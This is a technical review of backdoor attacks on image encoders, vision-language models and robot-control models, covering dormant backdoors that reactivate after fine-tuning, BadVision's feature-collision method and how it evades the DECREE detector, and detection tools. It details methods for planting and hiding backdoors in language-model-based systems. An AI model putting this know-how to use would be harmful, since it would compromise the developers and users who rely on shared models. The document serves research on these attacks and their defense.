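Even a trial fine-tuning can miss a backdoor if it uses the wrong data. Ning and colleagues built a version of their backdoor that only certain data activate, in their example handwritten digits with a white border. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0.44% after fine-tuning on ordinary digits and 99.84% after fine-tuning on bordered ones. With a mixture containing 40% bordered digits, it was only 4.97%, so a trial that included some of the activating data might still have missed the backdoor. Testing the model that will go into use, after its last round of training, is the reliable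 choice.

### The Hibernated and FAB attacks

Ning and colleagues' attack, Hibernated, is one of two earlier dormant attacks that Jin and colleagues use as baselines. It relies on clean training and backdoor training changing the weights in related ways, so a victim who fine-tunes on clean data also partly trains the backdoor. On MNIST, fine-tuning with 100 clean images raised the ASR from 0.16% to 98.22%. On three other ten-class datasets, the ASR after fine-tuning was between 90% and 99%. Updating more layers made the attack slightly stronger, whereas it weakens a latent backdoor. But in all these tests the attacker could draw data similar to the victim's, which is a generous assumption for someone who publishes a general-purpose encoder.

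FAB, an attack on language models by Gloaguen and colleagues, uses no trigger in the input in its basic form. Fine-tuning alone is meant to activate the unwanted behavior. In one test, Phi-2 mentioned a particular company in 0.3% of its answers at release. That rose to between 44% and 65% after users fine-tuned it on code, mathematics or medical questions, but only to 0.6% after fine-tuning on general instructions, which directly contradict the planted behavior.

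Some of Gloaguen and colleagues' results suggest that the attack is sensitive to the user's choices, although they call it robust to them. With a small Llama model and medical data, doubling the user's learning rate cut the success rate from 43.6% to 0.6%, and using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning cut it to 8.8%. A user could escape this attack by accident, although an attacker whose model has thousands of users may not mind if the attack fails for many of them.

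### What Poison-then-Hide achieves

Jin and colleagues aimed to make a dormant backdoor that works when the victim updates every weight and trains the encoder for a different task from the one it was pretrained on. The attacker must still anticipate the family of tasks and the target class. The attacker trains the encoder on the expected task and the backdoor together, then trains it further so that the trigger no longer produces the target label. They tested the attack on ResNet-18, ResNet-50, CLIP and DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. In the main design, the victim fine-tunes on clean images that the attacker has not used.

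The table gives the ASR at release and after full fine-tuning when the attacker's and the victim's images come from the same dataset.

| Encoder and task | Poison-then-Hide | Hibernated | FAB | Latent backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 7.24% → 54.10% | 11.65% → 53.81% | 99.94% → 52.33% | Not listed |
| ResNet-50, RESISC | 0.01% → 87.05% | 6.96% → 12.30% | 97.25% → 22.40% | 1.27% → 2.26% |
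| CLIP, RESISC | 6.11% → 60.41% | 2.12% → 2.10% | 99.96% → 2.01% | 0.74% → 1.88% |
| ResNet-50, Camelyon17 | 57.63% → 97.78% | 83.26% → 97.33% | 63.28% → 97.42% | 55.46% → 50.66% |
| CLIP, Camelyon17 | 12.90% → 73.30% | 54.72% → 53.10% | 100.00% → 59.88% | 46.07% → 49.39% |

The clearest success is on RESISC, a dataset of aerial photographs in 45 classes, with "parking lot" as the target. There the attack success rate for ResNet-50 rose from almost zero to 87%, while no other attack exceeded 23%. On SVHN, Poison-then-Hide did no better than the other two attacks listed, and Hibernated's success rate also rose from low to high.

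The FAB results are weak evidence about the original attack. A dormant backdoor should have a low ASR at release, but this version's ASR was nearly 100% in four of the five tests and then fell substantially. Adapting FAB from language models to image encoders with a trigger evidently did not preserve the dormancy it was designed to have.

Jin and colleagues also tested a harder case, in which the attacker works with RESISC and the victim fine-tunes on UC Merced, which has its own photographs of parking lots. For Camelyon17, the tissue images, the victim trained on slides from three hospitals and the test used a fourth. These are the results for ResNet-50:

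| Attack | Camelyon17, ASR | Camelyon17, flip rate | UC Merced, ASR | UC Merced, flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 91.94% | 71.81% | 94.11% | 87.46% |
| Hibernated | 88.34% | 63.26% | 18.99% | 12.33% |
| FAB | 87.75% | 58.34% | 25.31% | 17.93% |
| Latent backdoor | 57.02% | 1.89% | 5.43% | 0.14% |

The ASR alone is misleading on Camelyon17 because the dataset has only two classes. The latent backdoor, for example, had a 57% ASR there but a flip rate of only 1.9%. The rates at release have the same problem. In the first table, the hidden ResNet-50 had an ASR of 57.63% on Camelyon17, but it classified only about 55% of clean images correctly, which is close to guessing, so we can't tell from the ASR whether the backdoor was dormant.

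On UC Merced, the flip rate was 49% for CLIP and 40% for DINOv2, compared with 87% for ResNet-50. No other targeted attack exceeded 6% on CLIP or DINOv2. The CLIP result is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±17 points over five runs. Jin and colleagues suspect that CLIP is harder to attack because clean fine-tuning changes its features more.

In a single run with ResNet-18 on SVHN, the ASR was 55% after the victim fine-tuned with LoRA, about the same as after full fine-tuning. Updating few weights apparently gave no protection in that run. But LoRA greatly weakened FAB in the language model test, so one run is not enough to show whether LoRA protects image encoders.

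### Two missing comparisons

The low ASR at release is less informative than it looks, because the hidden ResNet-50 classified only 2.09% of clean RESISC images correctly, about the rate of guessing among 45 classes. A model that cannot recognize parking lots has little basis for giving other images that label. The ASR of 0.01% is well below the guessing rate, so the model does seem to avoid the target label, but this may be mostly due to the classification layer, which the victim will replace.

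Testing a linear probe, trained on the frozen hidden encoder, with triggered images would show whether the features themselves are ordinary, but Jin and colleagues do not report this test. If the probe classified triggered images as "parking lot", the backdoor would be at least partly latent, and a developer who never fine-tuned the encoder would inherit it too.

They also give no ASR for a clean encoder that a victim has fine-tuned in the same way. Without that baseline, we can't rule out that their optimized trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, which would work without any tampering. On SVHN, the ASRs of three differently altered encoders ended within two percentage points of one another, as we might see if the trigger accounted for most of the attacks' success, provided that the attacks used similar triggers.

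The evidence that the tampering matters is better on RESISC. Jin and colleagues let the victim train on clean, correctly labeled copies of the images that the attacker had poisoned. The ASR was 99.65% when the victim's data included none of these 919 images, 7.22% when it included three quarters of them, and zero when it included all of them. If the trigger were a perturbation that fools any fine-tuned model, training on a few hundred particular photographs should not eliminate its effect so completely. The result also shows a practical weakness of the attack, since an attacker who takes images from a public dataset may choose ones that the victim also trains on.

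The SVHN results do not fit this pattern. In the runs used for comparison with MNIST, the victim's data included the entire set that the attacker's images came from, yet the attack success rate was 54%. Perhaps the attacker's images had little influence among the roughly 600,000 that the victim used, or perhaps the trigger depends less on the encoder in that task. A clean baseline would help to separate these explanations.

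### Why the backdoor comes back

Jin and colleagues attribute their success to the joint training. If an attacker teaches the encoder only the backdoor, the backdoor ends up in features that the victim's task doesn't need, and fine-tuning can overwrite them. If the encoder learns the real task at the same time, the backdoor can use the same features as the task. Fine-tuning is then more likely to preserve those features because the task needs them, which is similar to the explanation for TransTroj.

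To test this, they saved versions of the poisoned ResNet-50 at different points in training. The ASR passed 90% while clean accuracy on RESISC was still near 20%, so they could compare models with similar backdoors but different clean accuracy. Models with higher clean accuracy before the hiding stage tended to have a higher ASR after the victim's fine-tuning (r = 0.54).

This is moderate support, since the squared correlation means that a linear relationship with clean accuracy accounts for about 29% of the variation in the final ASR. Versions with higher accuracy had presumably also trained for longer, which could have made the backdoor more durable in some other way. The models also came from only five random seeds, so many of them must be stages of the same training run rather than independent cases. A stronger experiment would fix the length of training and vary only how much of the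 real task the encoder learns.

Learning the task does not by itself make a backdoor effective after fine-tuning. Hibernated reached 68% clean accuracy on RESISC before the victim's fine-tuning, but its ASR stayed below 20% afterwards. Higher accuracy in that attack was associated with a slightly lower ASR (r = −0.46). Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on the trigger. Jin and colleagues tried Gaussian noise, a wave pattern and the latent backdoor's trigger in place of their own trigger. All three could produce a high ASR in the poisoned encoder, but fine-tuning largely erased it.

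The joint training may explain why the backdoor survives, but not why it reappears, and Jin and colleagues write that they have not established a mechanism for this. In one of their tests on SVHN, the final ASR was 52% without the part of the training that pushes down the target label, compared with 59% for the full attack, which suggests that the suppression itself contributes little. The simplest reading is that the backdoor is durable and the suppression is weak, so fine-tuning removes the suppression sooner than the backdoor.

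Work on repairing backdoored models supports this reading. Shin and Park observed that after they trained a backdoor into a model and then trained it out, fine-tuning on clean data often brought part of it back. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) also warns that a very low ASR after a repair does not mean that the backdoor's features are gone. A carelessly repaired model may be much like one in which an attacker has deliberately hidden a backdoor.

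### How far the attack carries

Jin and colleagues tested the limits of their attack by changing the style of the images while keeping the labels. The attacker prepared a ResNet-18 for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, with the digit two as the target.

| Victim fine-tunes on | Test images | Clean accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | SVHN | 97.37% | 45.22% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 89.18% | 1.07% |
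| MNIST | MNIST | 99.39% | 0.04% |

Both datasets contain the digits 0 to 9, so the attacker had foreseen the target class exactly. Even so, the backdoor no longer worked when the victim fine-tuned on MNIST's handwritten digits. The first and middle rows use the same fine-tuned models. The trigger worked on photographs and failed on handwriting, although the models read most of the handwriting correctly. Overwriting during the victim's training therefore can't fully explain the failure.

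A smaller change in style weakened the attack less. With light noise added to the UC Merced images, the ASR stayed above 90%. Stronger noise lowered it to 36%, but also lowered clean accuracy from about 90% to 74%. Jin and colleagues therefore claim that the attack carries over to related tasks, not to arbitrary ones.

Li and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that their own attack needs no knowledge of the victim's task. They planted a dormant backdoor in a CLIP encoder using only ImageNet, then adapted the encoder with LoRA, as a victim would, to five other datasets of objects, flowers, food, pets and scenes. On every dataset, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from below 1% before fine-tuning to above 99% afterward. If this result holds up, an attacker would not need to foresee even the task family.

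It is hard to see how the attack can choose its target under those conditions. Li and colleagues use the first class of each dataset as the target. ImageNet's first class is a fish, and a flower dataset has no fish, so something must connect the trigger to the first flower on the victim's list. They argue that common concepts such as "dog" have similar features in different datasets, but that doesn't explain how the attack reaches a target that the attacker's data may not contain. They also don't report the attack success rate for a clean encoder after the same fine-tuning.

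Their result for full fine-tuning, an ASR of 96.5%, appears to come from an easier test, since the results under its default settings match those for an attacker who had half the classes of the victim's own dataset. The victims had only 16 training images per class, so fine-tuning may not have changed the encoder much. All five datasets consist of ordinary photographs, as ImageNet does, so none of them tests a change of style like the one from house numbers to handwriting.

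## Vision-language models that reuse a compromised encoder

A vision-language model (VLM) uses an encoder's output to generate text rather than a label, so an attacker who controls the encoder can influence everything the VLM writes about a picture. But attacks designed for classifiers do not always work on VLMs, because a VLM uses far more of the encoder's output than a classifier does.

### From patch vectors to an answer

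Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, studied two VLMs whose developers kept the encoder frozen. LLaVA-1.5 uses the CLIP vision transformer ViT-L/14-336, and MiniGPT-4 uses EVA ViT-G/14, which was pretrained to fill in missing parts of pictures. The CLIP encoder divides a picture 336 pixels wide into patches 14 pixels wide (hence the numbers in its name), which gives a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. It outputs 1,024 numbers per patch, or almost 590,000 per picture, whereas a classifier may use only 512.

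The patch vectors reach the language model through the projector. Let E be the clean encoder, E* the backdoored one, t the trigger and r the picture that the attacker wants the VLM to describe. If the collision is exact, so that E*(x ⊕ t) = E(r), then for every question q and answer a

$$f\big(a\mid P(E^*(x\oplus t)),\,\mathrm{emb}(q)\big)=f\big(a\mid P(E(r)),\,\mathrm{emb}(q)\big)$$

The VLM answers every question about the triggered picture as if it had been given r, so the attacker does not have to write answers or guess the questions. The equation also holds for any projector P and language model f that use these features, so the attacker does not need to know which VLM the victim will build.

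Near collisions are harder to achieve in a VLM than in a classifier because the language model also receives the position of each feature. Suppose an encoder represents a cat patch as (1, 0) and a dog patch as (0, 1). Two pictures that each contain both patches, one with the cat on the left and the other with the dog on the left, have the same average vector, (0.5, 0.5). A classifier that uses only the average cannot distinguish them, but a VLM that receives both patch vectors in order can.

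A high similarity score can also hide local failures. If all patch vectors have the same length, the cosine similarity between two whole outputs is the average cosine similarity between corresponding patches. A score of 0.85 could mean that every patch is fairly close to its counterpart, or that 85% match exactly and the other 15%, about 86 patches in LLaVA-1.5, are unrelated. The margin condition for a linear probe also has no simple counterpart here, because the language model makes a new choice for every word, and only experiments can show whether a near collision is close enough.

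Attacks that plant image–caption pairs give the attacker little ability to match the features of one particular picture. Liu and Zhang tested the poisoning attack of Carlini and Terzis and the first BadCLIP on two smaller CLIP encoders, using 4,000 pictures. The triggers raised the average similarity to a chosen target picture by at most 0.033, from 0.232 to 0.265. Captions determine features only loosely, which is a bigger obstacle when the target is a single picture. A trigger that moves features toward cats in general might still make a VLM mention a cat, and the test does not rule this out because Liu and Zhang measured only similarity to the target picture.

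### BadVision

Liu and Zhang's attack, BadVision, aims to make the VLM respond to any picture containing the trigger as if it were one picture chosen by the attacker. It requires the same resources as BadEncoder. The experiments used 5,000 photographs of everyday objects from PASCAL VOC as the shadow dataset.

The attack has two stages. The first closely resembles TransTroj's trigger optimization and produces a faint noise pattern that changes each pixel by at most 8 on a 0–255 scale. A trigger that already works to some extent requires smaller changes to the weights, which makes the tampering harder to detect.

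In the second stage the attacker fixes the trigger and trains the encoder on the shadow dataset X to minimize

$$-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\Big[\cos\big(E^*(x\oplus t),E(r)\big)+\cos\big(E^*(x),E(x)\big)+\cos\big(E^*(x\oplus\delta),E(x\oplus\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first two terms serve the same purposes as BadEncoder's collision and utility terms. The first uses the clean encoder's features for r, so BadVision does not need a separate anchor term. The third trains the encoder to respond to δ, a noise pattern other than the trigger, as a clean encoder would. This makes BadVision harder to detect than BadEncoder, and DECREE, a detector for backdoored encoders, failed to detect BadVision's backdoor in both CLIP and EVA.

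Liu and Zhang asked the VLMs to caption triggered pictures from five datasets and counted an attack as successful if the caption mentioned the target's main concept, such as a cat lying on a carpet. The ASR was 100% on all five datasets for LLaVA-1.5 and 98% to 99% for MiniGPT-4. In their published examples, LLaVA gave the same caption to pictures of a small boat, a parked airplane and two children with a stroller. It described a painting of a smiling woman who might be the Mona Lisa. The equation above predicts identical captions when the features nearly coincide.

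Unlike the tests of TransTroj and Poison-then-Hide, the BadVision experiments include an optimized universal perturbation on a clean encoder. With the same limit on pixel changes, it had an average ASR of 25% on LLaVA and 2% on MiniGPT-4, so most of BadVision's success comes from tampering with the weights. On VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people, the perturbation reached an ASR of 53% but lowered LLaVA's caption score only from 83.2 to 81.0. These two figures are hard to reconcile, but perhaps some captions mentioned the target's main concept and still fitted the picture.

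Liu and Zhang also ran eight benchmarks, some of which appear in the next table. COCO is a captioning task, scored by agreement with human captions. VQAv2 has questions about pictures, scored by accuracy. POPE has yes-or-no questions about whether particular objects are present, scored by F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model finds.

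| VLM and benchmark | Clean encoder | BadEncoder, no trigger | BadEncoder, trigger | BadVision, no trigger | BadVision, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO | 91.2 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 86.6 | 1.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VQAv2 | 78.5 | 37.7 | 38.4 | 78.4 | 35.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, POPE (random) | 86.9 | 0 | 0 | 86.8 | 1.2 |
| MiniGPT-4, COCO | 74.0 | 69.0 | 1.8 | 70.0 | 5.2 |
| MiniGPT-4, VQAv2 | 26.8 | 29.0 | 25.4 | 29.0 | 25.6 |
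| MiniGPT-4, POPE (random) | 83.0 | 82.5 | 65.3 | 82.9 | 61.6 |

Liu and Zhang report an average relative error of 77.6% for LLaVA across the eight benchmarks when the trigger is present. The scores they list imply a larger average loss, about 86% of the clean model's score. The same calculation for MiniGPT-4 gives about 45%, partly because that model answered few questions correctly even with a clean encoder.

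These averages combine different kinds of failure. LLaVA kept about 35% accuracy on the two question-answering benchmarks, but more than a third of the questions have only two possible answers, and it got 54% of those right, which is close to chance. Its accuracy on open-ended questions was 14.73%. The POPE score exaggerates the damage, since a model that always answers "no" has an F1 score of zero even if many of its answers are correct. A VLM that answers as if the picture were the Mona Lisa would answer "no" for most of the objects in POPE's questions.

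The backdoor also carried over from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 to the 13-billion-parameter version without further training, again with an ASR of 100% and no false activations on clean pictures. The two versions share the CLIP encoder but have different language models, so this is direct evidence that the backdoor does not depend on one particular language model. Reusing the encoder also saves the attacker work, although making it took 8 hours, compared with 1.5 to 5 hours for the other attacks Liu and Zhang tested on the smaller LLaVA.

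In one driving example, the attacker's target was a picture of a clear, tree-lined road, and the triggered picture showed vehicles stopped at a red light. The larger LLaVA answered that the driver could keep going, and then that an immediate left turn was safe. Both answers fit the target picture, so a follow-up question would not expose the error. This is a single demonstration, and Liu and Zhang did not measure how often such errors occur in a driving system.

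An untargeted version of the attack pushes the features of triggered pictures away from their normal values instead of toward a target. It took two hours to prepare and reduced LLaVA's score from 91.2 to 2.4 on COCO and from 78.5 to 0.5 on VQAv2. Many answers were fragments such as "The word or phrase." A user would notice these more easily than a fluent description of the wrong picture.

Other researchers have since repeated the targeted attack, with mixed results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, measured an ASR of 96.88% on LLaVA-1.5, against a false-alarm rate of 2.73% for a clean model. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on VLMs, the ASR was only 52.7%. That test used varied questions instead of a fixed request for a caption, and counted an answer as a success only if it named the main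 concept of the target, the Mona Lisa. When asked about color or background, a VLM can describe the painting without naming it, so this count may miss some successes. The benchmark also describes using one visible patch as the trigger for all the methods in this comparison. If that included BadVision, the attack would have lost the advantage of its optimized noise.

### BadEncoder on CLIP and on EVA

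BadEncoder had an attack success rate (ASR) above 99% in the classifiers that Jia and colleagues built on CLIP. In LLaVA-1.5, its average ASR was 2.2%, and the model no longer worked properly even on images without the trigger. The model's COCO score fell from 91.2 to 3.5, and it described an ordinary photograph of an airplane as a dark-colored dog sitting in a room. On EVA, BadEncoder worked almost as well as BadVision, with an ASR of 99% to 100% and only a moderate loss of quality on clean images.

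With CLIP, BadEncoder's training damaged the encoder without bringing triggered features close to the target's. The average similarity between the backdoored and clean encoders' features for ordinary pictures was only about 0.55, compared with 0.95 for BadVision, and the triggered features had a similarity of 0.59 to the target's. With EVA, BadEncoder kept ordinary features at about 0.87 and brought triggered ones to 0.72. That was enough for MiniGPT-4 to describe the target, but it may not be enough in another encoder, since even unrelated pictures have a similarity of about 0.5 in EVA and 0.29 in CLIP.

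Liu and Zhang suggest that CLIP is too small to learn BadEncoder's backdoor while keeping its normal function. Another of their experiments makes this doubtful as a full explanation. They removed both the optimized trigger and the third loss term from BadVision, which left an attack much like BadEncoder. On CLIP, this attack reached a similarity of only 0.66 to the target, but ordinary features stayed at 0.955. CLIP evidently had the capacity to preserve its normal features while learning an unoptimized trigger. The training settings, or some other difference between the two attacks, probably contributed to BadEncoder's collapse.

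How a developer uses the encoder also matters. Jia and colleagues trained a new classifier on the altered features, so it could adapt to small shifts. Liu and Zhang appear to have put altered encoders into finished VLMs, whose projectors were trained on the original features. Such a VLM resembles a zero-shot classifier with fixed text vectors, but it depends on many more features staying unchanged. Training a new projector might recover some of the lost quality, but it can't restore any information about the picture that the encoder has discarded.

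A high ASR in a classifier therefore does not predict success in a VLM. It shows that the trigger moves one vector into the region for the target class, which may be large. A VLM attack has to reproduce the target in enough detail for the VLM to describe it, and preserve enough detail from all other images to keep the VLM useful. Failure in one VLM also does not rule out success in another, as the result with EVA shows. A developer has to test a suspicious encoder in a given VLM to know what it would do in that VLM.

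### Backdoors in the projector or language model

Most research on VLM backdoors assumes an attacker who tampers with the VLM's own training and leaves the encoder alone. In the main experiments of Yang and colleagues, the attacker trains only the projector, using 3,000 examples, each with a picture, a question and an answer. When the trigger is present, the VLM outputs the phrase "you have been hacked lol" or inserts it into an otherwise normal answer. Across six attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen3-VL, the attack success rate for captions ranged from 82% to 100%.

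In *MTAttack*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) poison the instruction-tuning data, the examples from which a VLM learns to follow requests. They plant up to four triggers at once, each with its own target concept. With four triggers, the ASR was at least 98% on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2. They noticed that the trigger only has to separate triggered pictures from clean ones in the encoder's features, not make them resemble the target. The rest of the VLM can then learn to connect this new cluster with any concept. An attacker who alters only the encoder has to make the features of triggered pictures resemble the target's, because an untouched language model will describe whatever the features already represent.

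The location of the backdoor determines who inherits it.

| Part that carries the backdoor | Who inherits it | Typical output |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Anyone who builds on the encoder, with any projector or language model | Free text that describes the attacker's picture |
| Projector | Anyone who reuses the projector with a matching encoder and language model | A fixed phrase |
| Projector and language model together | Anyone who uses the finished VLM | A fixed phrase or concept |
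| Language model | Anyone who builds on the language model, even without an encoder | A fixed reply to a trigger word |

An attack on the projector and language model together has to be repeated for each VLM. Liu and Zhang compared BadVision with one such attack, ImgTrojan, which they trained to produce a fixed caption. They had to train it separately for the two sizes of LLaVA, and its ASR was 86.3% on the smaller model and 65.7% on the larger. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) shows that attackers can target the projector alone, since developers also reuse projectors as separate components.

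The last column of the table gives tendencies, and there are exceptions. *BackdoorVLM* trained only LLaVA's encoder, on data that paired triggered pictures with a fixed refusal, and the VLM gave the exact refusal 99.8% of the time. Another test froze the encoder and trained the other two parts to answer as if the picture were the Mona Lisa. This succeeded 93.8% of the time with a trigger blended into the whole image. The type of output alone therefore does not show which part is compromised. The fixed refusal may also depend on the language model used during the attack, whereas BadVision's training involves no language model.

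When a picture triggers a VLM's backdoor, the backdoor may be in the language model rather than the encoder. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that gives a malicious reply when the question contains a certain word. They then slightly alter a picture so that the encoder and projector turn part of it into nearly the same vector as the trigger word. The picture activates the backdoor although the question is harmless and the encoder is clean. They consider the encoder hard to backdoor because VLM developers usually freeze it. That is true for an attacker who controls only the VLM's training, but if the encoder was compromised before the developer downloaded it, freezing preserves the backdoor.

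### Robot-control models

Vision-language-action models extend VLMs to robots. They take a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and output movements. Developers usually fine-tune a general model for their own robot and tasks, so a backdoor planted in the general model has to survive that fine-tuning.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, designed the INFUSE attack for this situation. They first fine-tuned clean models on several tasks and measured how much each part changed. The image encoder, the projector and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that output movements and process the robot's own position. INFUSE plants the backdoor in the three stable parts together and leaves the others untouched. The trigger is an ordinary object in the scene, such as a blue mug.

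The ASR here has a different meaning from the one in classification. Let c₀ and c₁ be a normal model's rates of completing a task without and with the trigger, and let a₀ and a₁ be the same rates for the backdoored model. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\min\left\{1,\ \left(1-\frac{a_1}{c_1}\right)\frac{a_0}{c_0}\right\}$$

A high value means that the robot works normally without the trigger and fails with it. The value can be high even if the robot does not perform the movement that the attacker trained, so it measures sabotage better than it measures the attacker's control over the robot.

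After users fine-tuned the models on clean data, the results were as follows. BadVLA is an earlier attack on the same kind of model.

| Test | Model | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, simulated tasks | OpenVLA-7B | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| LIBERO, simulated tasks | π0.5 | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SimplerEnv, simulated tasks | SpatialVLA-4B | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| Real robot arm | OpenVLA | 79.8% | 36.6% |

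The LIBERO results with OpenVLA are the most convincing. With the trigger object in view, the backdoored model completed at most 5.4% of the tasks. A normal model completed 93% to 97% under the same condition, so the object itself was not an obstacle. The attacker and the users worked with tasks from the same family of simulations, which makes it easier for the backdoor to survive fine-tuning. However, the backdoor also survived in the SimplerEnv test, where the users fine-tuned on a separate robot dataset.

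The real-robot experiment is a weaker test because even the normal model completed only 29.3% of its tasks. When told to put an object into a box, the normal model succeeded in 18% of trials and the backdoored one in 2% with the trigger present. That gives an ASR of 88.9%, although the difference is only 16 percentage points.

Planting the backdoor in the parts of the model that change little during fine-tuning was essential to the attack. When Zhou and colleagues planted it in the whole model instead, the average attack success rate on LIBERO after fine-tuning was 42.2%, and when they used only the parts that change most, it was 10.8%. Training the whole model presumably lets the backdoor depend partly on weights that fine-tuning later changes.

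This is good evidence that robot-control models can inherit a backdoor from a shared base model. It is only indirect evidence about encoders, because Zhou and colleagues did not test a backdoor in the encoder alone. If a developer joined only the image encoder from an INFUSE model to a clean language model, the backdoor might not work.

### Faint triggers and further training

BadVision's trigger is too faint for people to notice, which also makes it fragile. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that pictures often change as they spread online, and that these changes can destroy the trigger. Their main experiments use unaltered files, so an ASR of 100% applies to an attacker who can deliver the triggered picture directly to the VLM. They leave open how to make a trigger both invisible and robust.

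Covering part of the picture may be less effective than compression, which alters every part of a faint pattern at once. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, covered triggered pictures patch by patch and found that a backdoored encoder's output barely changed until they had hidden almost half the trigger. The output then shifted sharply toward the features of the clean picture. This happened with small patch triggers and with patterns spread over the whole image.

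A physical object is a more robust trigger than either. INFUSE still had an ASR of 87.5% on LIBERO after strong JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make files smaller, and 91.5% with the strongest random noise that Zhou and colleagues tested. Someone who sees the mug may not suspect it, so an attacker does not always need an invisible trigger.

Further training of the encoder is another obstacle. Liu and Zhang fine-tuned the backdoored CLIP on 30,000 clean pictures from Flickr for three epochs, and the average ASR in LLaVA fell only from 100% to 94.17%. The similarity between triggered features and the target's fell from 0.85 to 0.79, so the training had begun to weaken the collision. They do not give the learning rate, so it is hard to judge how demanding the test was. They also tuned the encoder alone, whereas Lee and colleagues say most VLM developers now update the encoder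 and language model together. Joint training may use far more data, and it changes the patch features directly in response to errors in the VLM's answers.

In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which ranks combinations of encoders and language models, the top nine all use versions of SigLIP 2, a newer encoder. SigLIP encoders are trained on image–text pairs, as CLIP is, but BadVision's results for CLIP and EVA may not carry over to them, since BadEncoder behaved so differently on those two models. In tests on newer VLMs, Yang and colleagues attacked Qwen3-VL through its projector, and *BackdoorVLM* kept the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL frozen while poisoning the rest. Neither experiment shows whether a backdoor that starts in the encoder alone would survive joint training with a language model.

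## Detecting and removing a backdoor in an encoder

A developer who distrusts an encoder can inspect it before use, screen or correct the images that go through it, or retrain it. Researchers designed most older tools for classifiers, and many rely on class labels, which an encoder does not have.

### Why a search by class fails

Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign all images to a given class, and repeats this for every class. In a clean classifier, every class needs a fairly large pattern, but a backdoor's target class needs a much smaller one because the trigger already provides a shortcut to it. Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index that measures how far the smallest pattern falls below the rest, and flags the classifier as backdoored if the index is above 2.

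An encoder outputs a feature vector, so a detector has no classes to try. One workaround is to train a classifier on the encoder and scan the classifier instead. Feng, Tao and colleagues tried this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, using an encoder whose backdoor had a picture of the digit one as its reference image. They trained three classifiers on the encoder and scanned each with Neural Cleanse and ABS. ABS is another detector for classifiers, and its score is the success rate of the trigger it reconstructs.

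| Downstream task | Includes the target class | Neural Cleanse (backdoor if above 2) | ABS (backdoor if above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, house numbers | Yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| STL10, objects and animals | No | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | No | 1.49 | 0.36 |

All three classifiers use the same backdoored encoder, but the detectors found the backdoor only in the house-number classifier. A defender would therefore have to guess the attacker's target and have labeled data for a task that includes it. Feng and colleagues add that a zero-shot model has no classifier to scan. But a list of class descriptions turns such a model into a linear classifier, so Neural Cleanse could run on it, though the list would still have to include the target's description.

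Another approach, used by MNTD, is to train a detector on many clean and backdoored models. MNTD needs 2,048 of each. According to Feng and colleagues, creating one backdoored encoder by contrastive learning takes 48 hours. If clean ones take as long, a single machine would need about 22 years to produce all 4,096.

### Searching the encoder for a collision

Feng and colleagues' own detector, DECREE, looks for the feature collision directly. They measured the average cosine similarity among 1,024 random CIFAR10 images. With a clean encoder it was 0.22, and adding the trigger raised it only to 0.29. With a backdoored encoder it rose from 0.24 to 0.99. DECREE does not know the trigger, so it searches for a pattern with the same effect:

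1. Take some ordinary images, a random pattern t and a mask a. The mask sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it.
2. Put the pattern on every image and compute the feature vectors.
3. Adjust the pattern and the mask until the vectors have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, while keeping the mask as small as possible.
4. Divide the size of the mask by the size of the picture, and report a backdoor if the result is below 0.1.

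For N images and an encoder E, the search solves

$$\min_{a,t}\ \sum_{i,j}a_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q}\cos\big(E(x'_p),E(x'_q)\big)>0.99,\qquad x'=(1-a)\,x+a\,t$$

A solution always exists, even for a clean encoder, because a mask that is 1 everywhere replaces every picture with the pattern and makes all the vectors identical. Detecting a backdoor therefore depends on the pattern's size, not on whether a pattern exists.

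Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders. It detected 330 of the 333 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. The backdoored encoders were ResNets pretrained on CIFAR10 or ImageNet, and CLIP's ResNet-50. Their backdoors were made by BadEncoder or by the caption attack of Carlini and Terzis. DECREE needs only a small set of unlabeled images, less than a tenth of the pretraining data. It also separated clean from backdoored encoders when the images came from a different dataset. Scanning a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds.

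These good results depend on the backdoor giving triggered images similar features. All three misses were CLIP encoders whose backdoor came from captions about the digit one, and different captions pull triggered images toward somewhat different points. Weaker backdoors may spread the features further. In the models that Carlini and Terzis trained from scratch, triggered images had an average similarity of 0.78, so the real trigger would not have met DECREE's condition of 0.99. Feng and colleagues left out weak backdoors, testing only BadEncoder backdoors with an ASR of at least 99% and caption backdoors above a minimum strength.

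DECREE also assumes that a small pattern is enough to activate the backdoor. Feng and colleagues write that it may miss triggers spread over the whole image, as well as some stealthy attacks. It did fail to detect BadVision's backdoor.

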